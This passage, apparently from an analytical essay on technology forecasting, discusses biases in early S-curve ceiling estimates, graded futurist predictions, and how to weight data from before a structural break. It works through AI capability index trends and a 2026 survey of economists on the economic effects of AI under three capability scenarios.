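A common way to avoid both mistakes is to fit an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The standard version is the logistic curve:

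Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here Q(t) is adoption at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half of L. The forecaster chooses the values of L, k and t₀ that best fit the data so far.

Early data contain very little information about the ceiling. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is k × (1 − Q/L), where k is the initial rate, Q is current adoption and L is the ceiling. When adoption is at 5% of its ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a twentieth, and the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from that small slowdown. A few noisy years can hide the slowdown completely or make it look much larger.

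Wagenvoort measured the effect by generating 10,000 artificial adoption histories with a known ceiling and fitting a curve to each. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the true value, and the estimated midpoint came three years too early. The forecasts followed the true curve until adoption reached about 20%, then fell below it. The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve. Estimates of the growth rate, k, were about right throughout, so early data are a much better guide to how fast a technology is spreading than to how far it will spread.

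The fitting method also affects the estimates. Wagenvoort also tried ordinary non-linear least squares, which treats errors as equally large at every level of adoption. The typical estimate improved to 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from one-fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times that ceiling.

The thesis proposes a way to correct early estimates of the ceiling, which tend to be too low. The forecaster uses the estimated growth rate and noise to simulate histories with a known ceiling, fits curves to them at the same early stage, and calculates the average ratio of the estimated ceiling to the known one. Dividing the original estimate by this ratio corrects for the shortfall. In simulations at 5% adoption, the typical corrected estimate was right, and half of the corrected estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true ceiling.

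The correction performs worse when the noise is twice that of the main simulations, and the real solar data have about five times as much. It also requires that no structural break interrupts the curve, which is a problem for anyone forecasting just after a shift. For solar, the corrected curve gives about 9,000 GW by 2030, five times the 2024 level, and Wagenvoort presents this as an illustration of the method.

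Wagenvoort suggests that the bias helps explain why official forecasts of solar power were too low. It might explain why people who fitted S-curves made low forecasts, but the IEA mostly relied on a large model of energy costs and policies, so its errors need another explanation. The bias also doesn't explain the nuclear forecasts, which were too high.

Another chapter of the thesis makes up for the missing part of the curve by using 120 historical adoption curves from other technologies as a reference class, and it gives a range instead of a single line. For solar electricity in 2050, the middle estimate is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 470. The top of that range is 36 times the bottom, which doesn't seem excessive given how the nuclear and solar forecasts above turned out, even though solar's growth is not in doubt. The same method forecasts less wind power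 than many of the scenarios climate researchers use, so it isn't simply biased towards renewables.

### Lists of predictions that someone has graded

Three famous cases can show how large forecasting errors get and what causes them, but measuring how often forecasters are right requires grading a whole list of predictions. One of the best-known lists is from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each prediction from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% counted as accurate, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making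 organisation.

Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. The book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports this reading. Kahn and Wiener gave these innovations odds of up to 5 to 1 in favour, or 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were likelier than that. But Muehlhauser also warns that the 45% figure is hard to interpret, since nobody asked other experts in 1967 to assess the same 100 items.

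The best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. In each case the basic technology existed in 1967, and the prediction was mainly that it would get cheaper and spread. The worst-rated were human hibernation (twice), cheap missile defence, and nuclear explosives for mining and power. Human hibernation was impossible in 1967 and still is. But nuclear explosives already existed, so having a working technology did not guarantee that people would use it as expected.

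Two other evaluations found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than others. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, had experts assess forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, and those about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, such as weapons. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, found that forecasts for computers and robotics were more accurate than those for other fields, but couldn't explain why.

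Fye and colleagues also compared nine features of the forecasts and found that only the method and the length of the forecast made a significant difference. Quantitative methods were the most accurate about timing, while forecasts from experts had the highest share of events that eventually happened. This is some of the most direct evidence that predicting whether something will happen and predicting when it will happen are separate skills.

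The software engineer Dan Luu gave far lower scores to a different sample, the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu graded only predictions that were clear enough to judge and had come due, and rated 7% of Ray Kurzweil's accurate, 3% of Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. For comparison, Luu also graded some people remembered as good predictors, including the programmer Steve Yegge (50%) and the economist Bryan Caplan (100%).

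These percentages don't measure the same thing. Caplan mostly took the other side of other people's bad bets, which is a sound way to be right but requires few bold claims. A hit rate depends on how difficult the predictions are as well as on who makes them, so neither 45% nor 7% can be used as the probability that a new prediction will come true. Luu's explanation of why the futurists failed is more useful. They applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject and seldom examined their past mistakes. Around 2001, for example, Kurzweil expected computers to improve at an accelerating rate, when chip designers already knew of specific obstacles that were about to slow that improvement.

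### Which kinds of outcome are more predictable

Most items on these lists are about whether a capability will arrive or spread, and few are about its consequences once it has, so the evidence on particular kinds of outcome is uneven.

The evidence that an outcome can be foreseen is strongest for costs. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several simple rules on the histories of 62 technologies. The best was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A rule under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such models with expert forecasts of what energy technologies would cost in 2019. The models were more accurate, though both the models and the experts underestimated progress for almost every technology.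 These results would have been of little help in forecasting the cost of American nuclear reactors, which rose as utilities built more of them. A forecaster should therefore check that costs have actually been falling with production before extending the trend.

It is fairly easy to predict that adoption of a technology will grow, but hard to predict by how much. The nuclear, internet and solar forecasters all correctly expected growth, but the long-range capacity forecasts were often wrong by a factor of six or more, some too high and others too low. Forecasts over a few years should be more accurate, because early data give a good estimate of the growth rate and large plants take years to build.

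Fye and colleagues found that predicted events were as likely to happen before the forecast date as after it, so forecasts of dates have no consistent bias to correct for. But individual forecasts can be wrong by decades. In its 1969 study, the US Atomic Energy Commission planned on having commercial breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they use, from 1984. It calculated the cost of delays of up to ten years, but American utilities still have no commercial breeder reactors.

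Much less evidence exists on whether forecasters can foresee a technology's main use. Kahn and Wiener's forecast about nuclear explosives failed, and the 1982 videotex study predicted several uses correctly but on the wrong platform. Nobody seems to have graded a large sample of such forecasts separately from other kinds.

The same is true of which firms or designs will win. Developers had invested heavily in at least 19 reactor designs, according to Gielecki and Hewlett, and the two that succeeded in the US owed much to the navy's early work on submarines. By 1967 those two were clearly ahead. The Commission later expected the breeder to join them, but it didn't. This is consistent with current leaders being a safer bet than their predicted successors, but the evidence comes from only one industry.

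Forecasts of social effects are the hardest to assess because they tend to be vague. Luu couldn't score most of the predictions of Alvin Toffler or John Naisbitt, two of the most widely read writers on social change. We therefore can't tell whether social effects are harder to foresee than prices or whether forecasts of them are just harder to grade.

### Weaknesses of the record

The nuclear, internet and solar forecasts are famous because they were so wrong. People rarely retell a forecast that was 10% too high, so a forecaster who relies on remembered cases will overestimate how large errors usually are. Selection can also make the record look better than it was. Wagenvoort required each of the 120 adoption curves to cover a complete S-curve, which tends to exclude technologies that collapsed before levelling off. Forecasters can avoid both problems by taking cases from a list that someone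 compiled without knowing the results, such as every technology that a trade journal covered in a given year, and keeping the unremarkable ones.

Even a fair sample may be too small. If a new case is as likely as any of the n past cases to have the largest or smallest error, the chance that its error falls outside the range of the earlier errors is 2/(n + 1). That chance is one half with three past cases and doesn't fall to one in ten until there are 19. A forecaster with only a handful of cases should therefore use a range wider than that of the past errors.

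Graders also disagree about which predictions came true. Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy rate of 86%. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that one article cited in support of that figure, and got 7%. A reference class isn't much use if its hit rate depends that heavily on who grades it. Albright's eight judges also differed greatly in how many predictions they accepted. They agreed most on plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". A forecaster can have two people grade each case separately and calculate the result under both sets of grades. It's better to report the number of vague cases than to drop them, because dropping them leaves a sample of unusually precise forecasters.

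Finally, a new technology may not fit any class, or may fit several. In 1967, a forecaster could have classed a nuclear reactor as electrical equipment, which gets cheaper as manufacturers make more of it, or as a large construction project, which often runs over budget. Suppose that costs halve within ten years in 60% of cases in the first class and 10% in the second. A forecaster with no reason to prefer either class would weight them equally and estimate a 35% chance that reactor costs would halve within ten years.

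Evidence can then change the weight given to each class. The 15% rise in the Tennessee Valley Authority's estimate might be four times as likely for a construction project as for a piece of equipment. In that case, the weights shift from equal to 0.2 for equipment and 0.8 for construction. If the rates within each class stay the same, the probability that costs will halve falls from 0.35 to 0.20. These invented rates matter less here than writing down both classes in 1966, when nuclear power still looked cheaper than coal.

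## How much data from before the shift to keep

Reference classes come from other technologies, but forecasters often have a record of the present technology too. Soon after a shift, most of that record is out of date. Discarding everything from before the shift is often a mistake. It removes a *bias*, a tendency to miss in one direction, but leaves so few observations that chance can badly distort the estimate. Slightly misleading old data can be worth keeping if there are a lot of them.

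### The simplest case

Suppose a market's monthly growth rate varies randomly around a steady average with variance v, and a shift changes the average by d percentage points but leaves the variance the same. A forecaster who wants to estimate the new average has n₁ months of data from before the shift and n₂ from after it.

The forecaster gives the old mean a weight of w and the new mean a weight of 1 − w. The expected squared error is then

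w²d² + w²v/n₁ + (1 − w)²v/n₂

Here w²d² is the squared bias from using the old mean, and the other terms come from chance variation in the two means. The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which happens when w(d² + v/n₁) = (1 − w)v/n₂. Solving for w gives

w = (v/n₂) / (d² + v/n₁ + v/n₂)

With 40 months before the shift, 4 after it, and a variance of 1, the results are:

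| Change in the average (d) | Best weight on the old mean | Error with the best weight | Error with new data only | Error with all 44 months counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 3.33 |

When the change is 0.5, the old data should get almost half the weight, and using them cuts the expected squared error roughly in half. When the change is 2, using them barely helps. The table also shows that discarding the old data never gives an error above 0.25, however small the change was, while the error from treating all months equally grows with the square of the change. So a forecaster with no idea of the size of the change is safer using only the new data.

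These are errors in estimating the average growth rate. The rate in any single month also varies randomly, and no weighting can remove that variation. When d is 0.5, the best weight therefore reduces the error in predicting next month's rate only from 1.25 to 1.13.

*Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives an equivalent formula for the weight on each observation. A new month should count 1 + n₁d²/v times as much as an old one, which is 11 times when d is 0.5 and 161 times when d is 2. Old months outnumber new ones ten to one, so the two periods have about equal influence when d is 0.5.

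Real forecasts usually involve other variables as well as an average. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, prove a more general result for regression models, under the simplifying assumption that the predictors are unrelated to the random errors. Old data are more useful when the change was small and when few observations have arrived since. They are also more useful if the series has become noisier since the change, because each old observation is then more precise than a new one.

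### Estimating the change from a few points

The formula requires the forecaster to know d, but the only evidence about d comes from the same four new months. The difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.52, so if the true change is 0.5, the forecaster could easily observe a change of 0 or 1. The formula gives the old mean a weight of 0.91 if the forecaster enters 0 for d, and 0.20 if the forecaster enters 1.

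The observed change also tends to be too large. Its square averages d² + v/n₁ + v/n₂, which is 0.525 in this example, where the true d² is 0.25. The forecaster can subtract the expected excess of 0.275 from the square before using the formula, and treat a negative result as zero. This corrects most of the overestimate, but the estimate is as noisy as before.

Pesaran and colleagues show that, in long series, getting the date of the change right generally matters more than knowing its exact size. But a forecaster who tries many dates and picks the one that best separates the data into two periods will partly be fitting noise.

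Simulations show how much these problems reduce accuracy. Pesaran and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial series for each of several situations, including one where the average changes after 95 of 100 observations. The table below gives the squared forecast error as a fraction of the error from weighting all the data equally, so lower is better and anything above 1 is worse than ignoring the change. The size of the change is measured in standard deviations of the noise.

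| Method | Change of 0.5 | Change of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights, true date and size known | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Best weights, date and size estimated | 1.02 | 0.32 |
| New data only, date estimated | 1.04 | 0.32 |

When the change is large, the forecaster can find it in the data, and having to estimate it adds little error to the forecast. A forecaster who has to estimate a small change would do better to ignore it.

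Pesaran and Timmermann had already found something similar in simulations. Using an estimated break to choose how much old data to keep, by balancing bias against noise, generally gave slightly larger forecast errors than discarding all the old data. The theory that favours keeping some old data is correct, but errors in estimating the break cancelled the gain. Even when the change was large and came after observation 75 of 100, the average estimate of its date was observation 62.

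### Testing whether a break matters

The usual statistical tests for a structural break check whether anything changed. For forecasting, it is more useful to know whether the change was large enough to justify discarding the old data. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) introduces a test for this.

In the growth example, using only the new data is as accurate as weighting all 44 months equally when d² = v/n₁ + v/n₂, which makes d about 0.52. A true change of 0.5 is just below that threshold, so a forecaster who had to choose between the two methods should use all the data, even though the average has changed.

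The test statistic is the squared difference between the two means, divided by v/n₁ + v/n₂. The usual test for a break has a cutoff of 3.84, which the statistic exceeds 5% of the time if nothing has changed. Boot and Pick's test has a cutoff of 7.00, which the statistic exceeds 5% of the time if the change is exactly at their threshold. With 40 old months and 4 new ones, the observed difference must be at least 1.39 percentage points to exceed their cutoff, compared with 1.03 for the usual one.

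Those figures apply when the forecaster knows the date of the break. If the date must be estimated from the data, the usual test has a threshold of 8.85, while Boot and Pick's threshold is between about 11 and 24, depending on how early in the series the break seems to be. Their threshold is so high because a poorly estimated date makes the forecast from new data worse, so only a larger break can justify using that forecast.

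Boot and Pick applied the test to a large database of economic and financial series and found that breaks that matter for forecasting were two to three times rarer than the usual test suggests. Forecasts that accounted for only those breaks were also substantially more accurate on average. So even when a technological shift is beyond doubt, a particular series, such as total employment, may have changed so little that forecasters should keep using its old data.

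The test favours keeping the old data, since it drops them only when the evidence is strong. That suits economic series, where most breaks are small. It works less well when a forecaster has good reason to expect a large change, because the forecast error from wrongly keeping old data has no upper limit.

### Methods that need less information about the break

A forecaster can avoid choosing a cutoff date by averaging forecasts made from all the data, from all but the oldest observation, from all but the oldest two, and so on. Recent observations count for more because every forecast uses them. In one of Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations of a small break late in the series, this average had 79% of the error of using all the data equally, compared with 86% for discarding everything before the estimated break. When the break was large, the average did worse than discarding the earlier data,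 at 56% compared with 40%.

Pesaran and colleagues instead calculate the best weights for each possible date of the change and average them, treating all dates as equally likely. For a long series of T observations, the weight on observation t is approximately proportional to −ln(1 − t/T), which rises slowly at first and steeply at the end. In the growth example, the last four months would get 30% of the total weight whatever the size of the change. The best share is 52% for a change of 0.5 and 94% for a change of 2, so this method is a reasonable compromise only when the change is small.

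In the simulations with a change after observation 95, this method had an error of 0.95 for the small change and 0.78 for the large one, on the same scale as the table above. When the forecaster knew that the change had come in the last quarter of the series but before the last 2%, the errors fell to 0.91 and 0.47. Someone forecasting the effects of a confirmed technological shift often knows roughly when the change came, since products have launch dates.

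The same paper tests these methods on real data by using the *yield curve*, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, to forecast GDP growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the weights that treat all break dates as equally likely reduced the average squared error by about 10% compared with counting all the data equally. Using only data from after the estimated break increased it by 11%. But from 2001 to 2006, forecasts four quarters ahead with the same weights had 32% more error than those that counted all the data equally. All these averages count larger economies more.

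Another approach is to keep the old model and adjust its forecasts by its recent errors. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry have studied these adjustments, known as *intercept corrections*. In the growth example, the old model's average error since the shift is the new mean minus the old mean. Adding the whole error to the old forecast gives the new mean, and adding half of it gives the midpoint between the two means, so choosing how much of the error to add is the same as choosing w.

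Intercept corrections are more useful for models with several parts. If a forecaster believes that a shift raised sales without changing how sales respond to price, correcting the level preserves the price response estimated from the old data. However, the correction can be noisy. Adding only the latest month's error adapts fastest, but in the growth example it gives an expected squared error of 1 instead of 0.25.

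A forecaster can also learn from earlier breaks. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006) treat a model's parameters after each break as draws from a common distribution. They estimate that distribution from the breaks so far and use it as the starting point for the latest period. The distribution also lets them allow for another break before the forecast date, which the weighting formula assumes won't happen.

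A simple version of this idea replaces d² in the formula for w with the average squared size of earlier changes. The resulting weight works best on average across changes like those. Suppose three earlier shifts changed a market's growth rate by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 percentage points. The average square is 1.17, and the old mean gets a weight of 0.17. The four new months then affect the new mean but no longer affect its weight. If the earlier shifts all raised growth, the forecaster should also add the average increase to the old mean before combining it with the new one.

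Three earlier shifts make a very small reference class, and many technologies have had no earlier shifts. The forecaster can use shifts in similar technologies instead, though choosing which ones to include raises the same problems as choosing any reference class.

### An example: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines AI models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the record rose by about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025.

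Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier test for a break, based on 17 record-setting scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The researchers fitted a single straight line to the scores, then two lines that met at each of 5,000 possible dates. The best fit put the break in April 2024, with scores rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers used measures that penalise the extra complexity. These still favoured a break by about 5.7 to 1, which would give someone who started at even odds an 85% probability that there was one.

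The date is much less certain. Its 90% range runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the first reasoning models were released in September. Scores from the older kind of model also suggest that progress sped up before that release. Their best score hardly changed between March 2023 and February 2024, then rose by 11 points over the next year. The slope of 6 therefore averages a year of almost no progress with a year of rapid progress.

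The change may not have happened on a single date. The researchers did not compare their two lines with a smooth acceleration, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous. If the change was gradual, no date separates good data from bad. Pesaran and colleagues show that when an average drifts a little in every period, the best weights decline steadily with the age of the data.

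Suppose, though, that a forecaster in April 2025 accepted September 2024 as the date of the break and wanted to predict the record in November 2026. Only four reasoning models had set records by then. A line through their scores rises by 15.6 points a year, with a standard error of 2.9. A line through the ten record-setting models of the older kind rises by 6.4, with a standard error of 1.2. (These calculations use scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, so nobody could have made exactly this forecast at the time.)

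The formula for w also works for slopes if the squares of the standard errors replace v/n₁ and v/n₂:

w = 2.9² / (9.2² + 1.2² + 2.9²) = 0.09

Even with four new observations, the old slope gets a weight of only 9% because the change was large compared with the noise. By June 2026, with 13 record-setting reasoning models, its weight is below 1%.

The table gives forecasts for 9 November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day, and the model set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

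| Method | Data to April 2025 | Data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old line continued | 146 | 146 |
| Old slope, starting from the new scores | 154 | 159 |
| Weighted mixture of slopes | 170 | 168 |
| New data only | 171 | 168 |
| Actual record | 174 | 174 |

Continuing the old line gives a forecast 28 points too low, which is two years of progress even at the new rate. Starting from the new scores but keeping the old slope, a kind of intercept correction, removes less than a third of that error in the April 2025 forecast because the main change was in the slope. Using the new data alone did best, but it beat the mixture by only a point in 2025 and by almost nothing in 2026. The mixture was slightly worse because progress was even faster than the new slope implied. If the record had been below 170, the mixture would have been closer, so this one result is little evidence against mixing.

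The forecast from four models was also closer than the one from thirteen, but that was luck. The four-model forecast's 90% interval runs from about 155 to 187. With the data to June 2026, Epoch AI's interval for a new record on that date is about 164 to 174, less than a third as wide.

A rough version of Boot and Pick's test, applied to the slopes, gives a statistic of 8.8 in April 2025. That exceeds the threshold for a forecaster who already knew the date of the break (7.0), but not the threshold for one who had to estimate the date from the data (about 14). It's hard to say which threshold applies. The release of the first reasoning models had a publicly known date, but people may have singled it out partly because scores rose quickly afterwards. By June 2026 the statistic is 34, well above both thresholds, though they assume much longer series than this one.

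The record of 174 raises the same problem again. Epoch AI's trend line gives 170 for 1 January 2027, which is too low for the next record because that must be above 174. Adding all of November's six-point miss raises the forecast to 176, which is reasonable if the miss reflects a lasting rise in the level but too low if progress has sped up again. On 17 November Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The high score therefore wasn't unique to one model, but two scores from the same month give almost no information about a new slope.

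## Forecasting consequences under stated scenarios

In the taxi example, before the ministry published anything, the forecaster had written down how likely each outcome would be if the shift happened. Most real forecasters publish only an unconditional forecast, so when the shift happens they have to work out what they would have expected from it. By then they know how it happened and have probably heard many confident opinions about what comes next. Collecting conditional forecasts before the shift is safer. A recent survey about AI and the American economy shows how to do this and how hard the answers can be to interpret.

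### A survey with three scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the questions took eight hours on average to answer.

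The researchers described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any programming job of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work and cuts years of research to months or days.

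The scenarios describe only what AI systems can do, and the researchers reminded participants that regulation or slow integration could delay the use of these capabilities. A capability counts only if an AI system is as cheap and reliable as a human professional.

Each participant gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast growth, employment, inequality and other outcomes, both unconditionally and under each scenario. The table shows the economists' answers. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

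| Scenario | Average probability | Median growth forecast, 2025–2029 (per year) | Median participation forecast, start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 61.5% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 60.7% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 59.3% |
| Unconditional | | 2.5% | 61.0% |

Weighting the three growth forecasts by the probabilities gives 2.47%, very close to the 2.5% that the economists forecast directly. These are medians from different people, so they didn't have to match this closely.

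Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey, which is a weakness of the sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the underrepresented groups.

### Checking that the answers fit together

People who answer dozens of conditional questions often contradict themselves. Karger and colleagues ran seven checks and emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers failed at least one. Participants could revise an answer, or keep it if they had meant it.

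Only one check led to exclusion. It required the unconditional forecast to lie between the lowest and highest conditional forecasts, since a person who expects at least 2% growth in every scenario can't expect 1.8% overall. This is true of medians as well as averages.

The other checks mostly caught odd but possible answers, such as growth above 30% a year. One flagged anyone who disagreed with more than 85% of participants about whether AI would raise or lower an outcome. That probably catches typing errors, but it could also nudge dissenters towards the majority and hide some of the disagreement the researchers wanted to measure. The overall effect was small. Leaving out either the checks or the weights would have raised the economists' growth forecast for the rapid scenario from 3.3% to 3.5%.

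The check on weighted averages was very loose. Under the rule as written, a forecaster who predicted 2.5% growth unconditionally would have passed even if their three scenarios had a weighted average of 14%. Forecasters who check their own numbers should want the two figures to match within a few tenths of a percentage point.

The ranges have to fit together too. Suppose an economist gives the rapid scenario a probability of 0.4 and expects growth of 4% if it happens, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The economist's unconditional forecast is 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The averages are consistent if growth would otherwise be 1.5%. For the ranges, the relevant rule is the law of total variance:

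V = p·V_R + (1 − p)·V_N + p(1 − p)(m_R − m_N)²

Here p is the probability of the rapid scenario, m_R and V_R are the mean and variance of growth if it happens, and m_N and V_N are the mean and variance if it doesn't. The first term is 0.4 × 1.5² = 0.9 and the last is 0.24 × 2.5² = 1.5, so the total variance is at least 2.4 and the standard deviation is at least 1.55. The economist's 0.8 is impossible, whatever they believe about growth without rapid progress. Either they are too sure of the unconditional forecast or they don't really believe the rapid scenario has a probability of 0.4.

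Karger and colleagues report contradictions of this kind in 11–21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, though a table in the paper's appendix gives 6–16%. Some of the contradictions may come from the smooth curves the researchers fitted to each person's answers. In the general public's forecasts, the share was as high as 42%.

### The centre and the range

If a forecaster adopts the economists' view and the rapid scenario comes true, the median growth forecast rises from 2.5% to 3.3%. The range should also change. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual forecasts into one distribution, whose 10th–90th percentile range is 0.73% to 4.56% unconditionally and 1.21% to 6.42% in the rapid scenario.

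The bottom of the range rises by half a point and the top by almost two. A forecaster who simply shifted the old range up by 0.9 points, the change in the pooled median, would put the 90th percentile at about 5.4%, a full point too low.

Learning whether rapid AI progress happens doesn't make the forecast less certain on average. The standard deviation is 1.49 points unconditionally. It falls to 1.36 if rapid progress is ruled out, which the economists think is by far the more likely result, and rises to 1.98 if rapid progress happens, because nobody has seen an economy with AI like that.

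The increase in spread also depends on the outcome. In the rapid scenario, the economists' standard deviation for 2030 rises by a third for growth and by 12% for participation, but by less than 2% for median household income. No single rule for widening a range will work for every outcome, so a forecaster should give both a central estimate and a range for each outcome in each scenario.

### The lag between capability and use

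Growth of 3.3% looks low for a world in which AI outperforms people at most work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey it helped run, lists the economists' reasons for this forecast. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset some of the gains, or thought shortages of power, chips and data centres would limit them.

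Forecasters can also estimate the length of the lag. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" between the time when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the time when it actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. The estimate starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. AI has so far spread faster. Capable AI could shorten the gap by doing much of the work of installing itself, while regulation could lengthen it. This is one person's estimate, but its definition and numbers make it more useful than the general remark that adoption takes time.

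The lag matters more here because the survey's scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while its growth question covers the five years up to the *start* of 2030. The most capable systems could easily arrive too late to affect growth in that period.

But the lag can't explain everything. For 2045–2049, some 15 years after the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast is still only 3.5%. With a ten-year lag, AI would be doing half of knowledge work by about 2040. Economists who attribute the small effect to slow adoption must therefore expect a much longer lag, or a boost to growth that is already over by 2045. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may also have stayed too close to the charts of past growth displayed next to the questions.

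### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Cunningham (2025), whom Karger and colleagues quote, concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If that is right, most of the argument about consequences should disappear once everybody can see how capable AI has become; otherwise, most of it will remain.

Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts. If you picked an economist at random, then a scenario according to that economist's probabilities, then a growth rate from that economist's forecast for the scenario, the growth rate would vary between draws for four reasons. The researchers calculated how much of the variance was due to each. They first combined the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for full ranges only in the unconditional and rapid cases.

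The table compares the economists with two forecasters the researchers invented as an illustration. One gives the rapid scenario a 40% probability and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% probability and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't.

| Why the growth rate varies | Two invented forecasters | Economists, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person is unsure about growth even within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
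| People disagree about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Growth differs between scenarios, and each person is unsure which will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Growth differs between scenarios, and people disagree about which will happen | 11% | 0.3% |

The invented pair disagree mainly about AI, and the method detects this. The economists instead disagree mainly about growth within a scenario. Only 5.1% of the variance lies between scenarios, and hardly any of that is disagreement. The AI experts show the same pattern, with disagreement about growth within a scenario accounting for 14.3% of the variance and disagreement about the scenarios for 0.5%.

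When economists assume the same scenario, their growth forecasts differ with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. Their disagreement about whether rapid progress will happen adds less than 0.1 points.

The second figure is so small because the economists expect rapid progress to add only about one point to growth. If one of them gives it a probability of 10% and another 30%, that difference moves their unconditional forecasts apart by 0.2 points. In the invented example, rapid progress adds more than five points, so the same disagreement about AI would move the forecasts apart by more than five times as much. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect very large effects, even if the economists in this survey disagree about something else.

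There are several reasons to doubt the exact shares. One is that combining the slow and moderate scenarios counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, so by a rough calculation this disagreement accounts for 1–2% of the total variance, which is not enough to change the result.

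The researchers also dropped incoherent forecasts from this analysis. A forecast tends to fail the variance test when someone expects very different growth in the rapid scenario, or thinks that scenario fairly likely, while remaining confident overall. The scenarios matter a great deal to these forecasts, so dropping them makes the scenarios look less important. For growth up to 2030, the researchers dropped 7% of the economists' forecasts, probably too few to overturn a ratio of about 50 to 1. They dropped 38% of the public's, so the public's results deserve much less trust. Capping growth at 10% in the pooled distributions also makes the scenarios look less important, because it removes the most extreme effects of rapid progress.

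Two people can imagine different AI when they read the same scenario, and will then seem to disagree about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is limited, because most participants who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics than described.

That defence is reasonable for 2030 but weak for 2050. A scenario for 2030 specifies little about what AI will be able to do in 2045, so economists who expect different progress after 2030 will give different forecasts within the same scenario. Disagreement within scenarios makes up 39.7% of the variance in the economists' participation forecasts for 2050, and nobody can tell how much of that disagreement is about AI.

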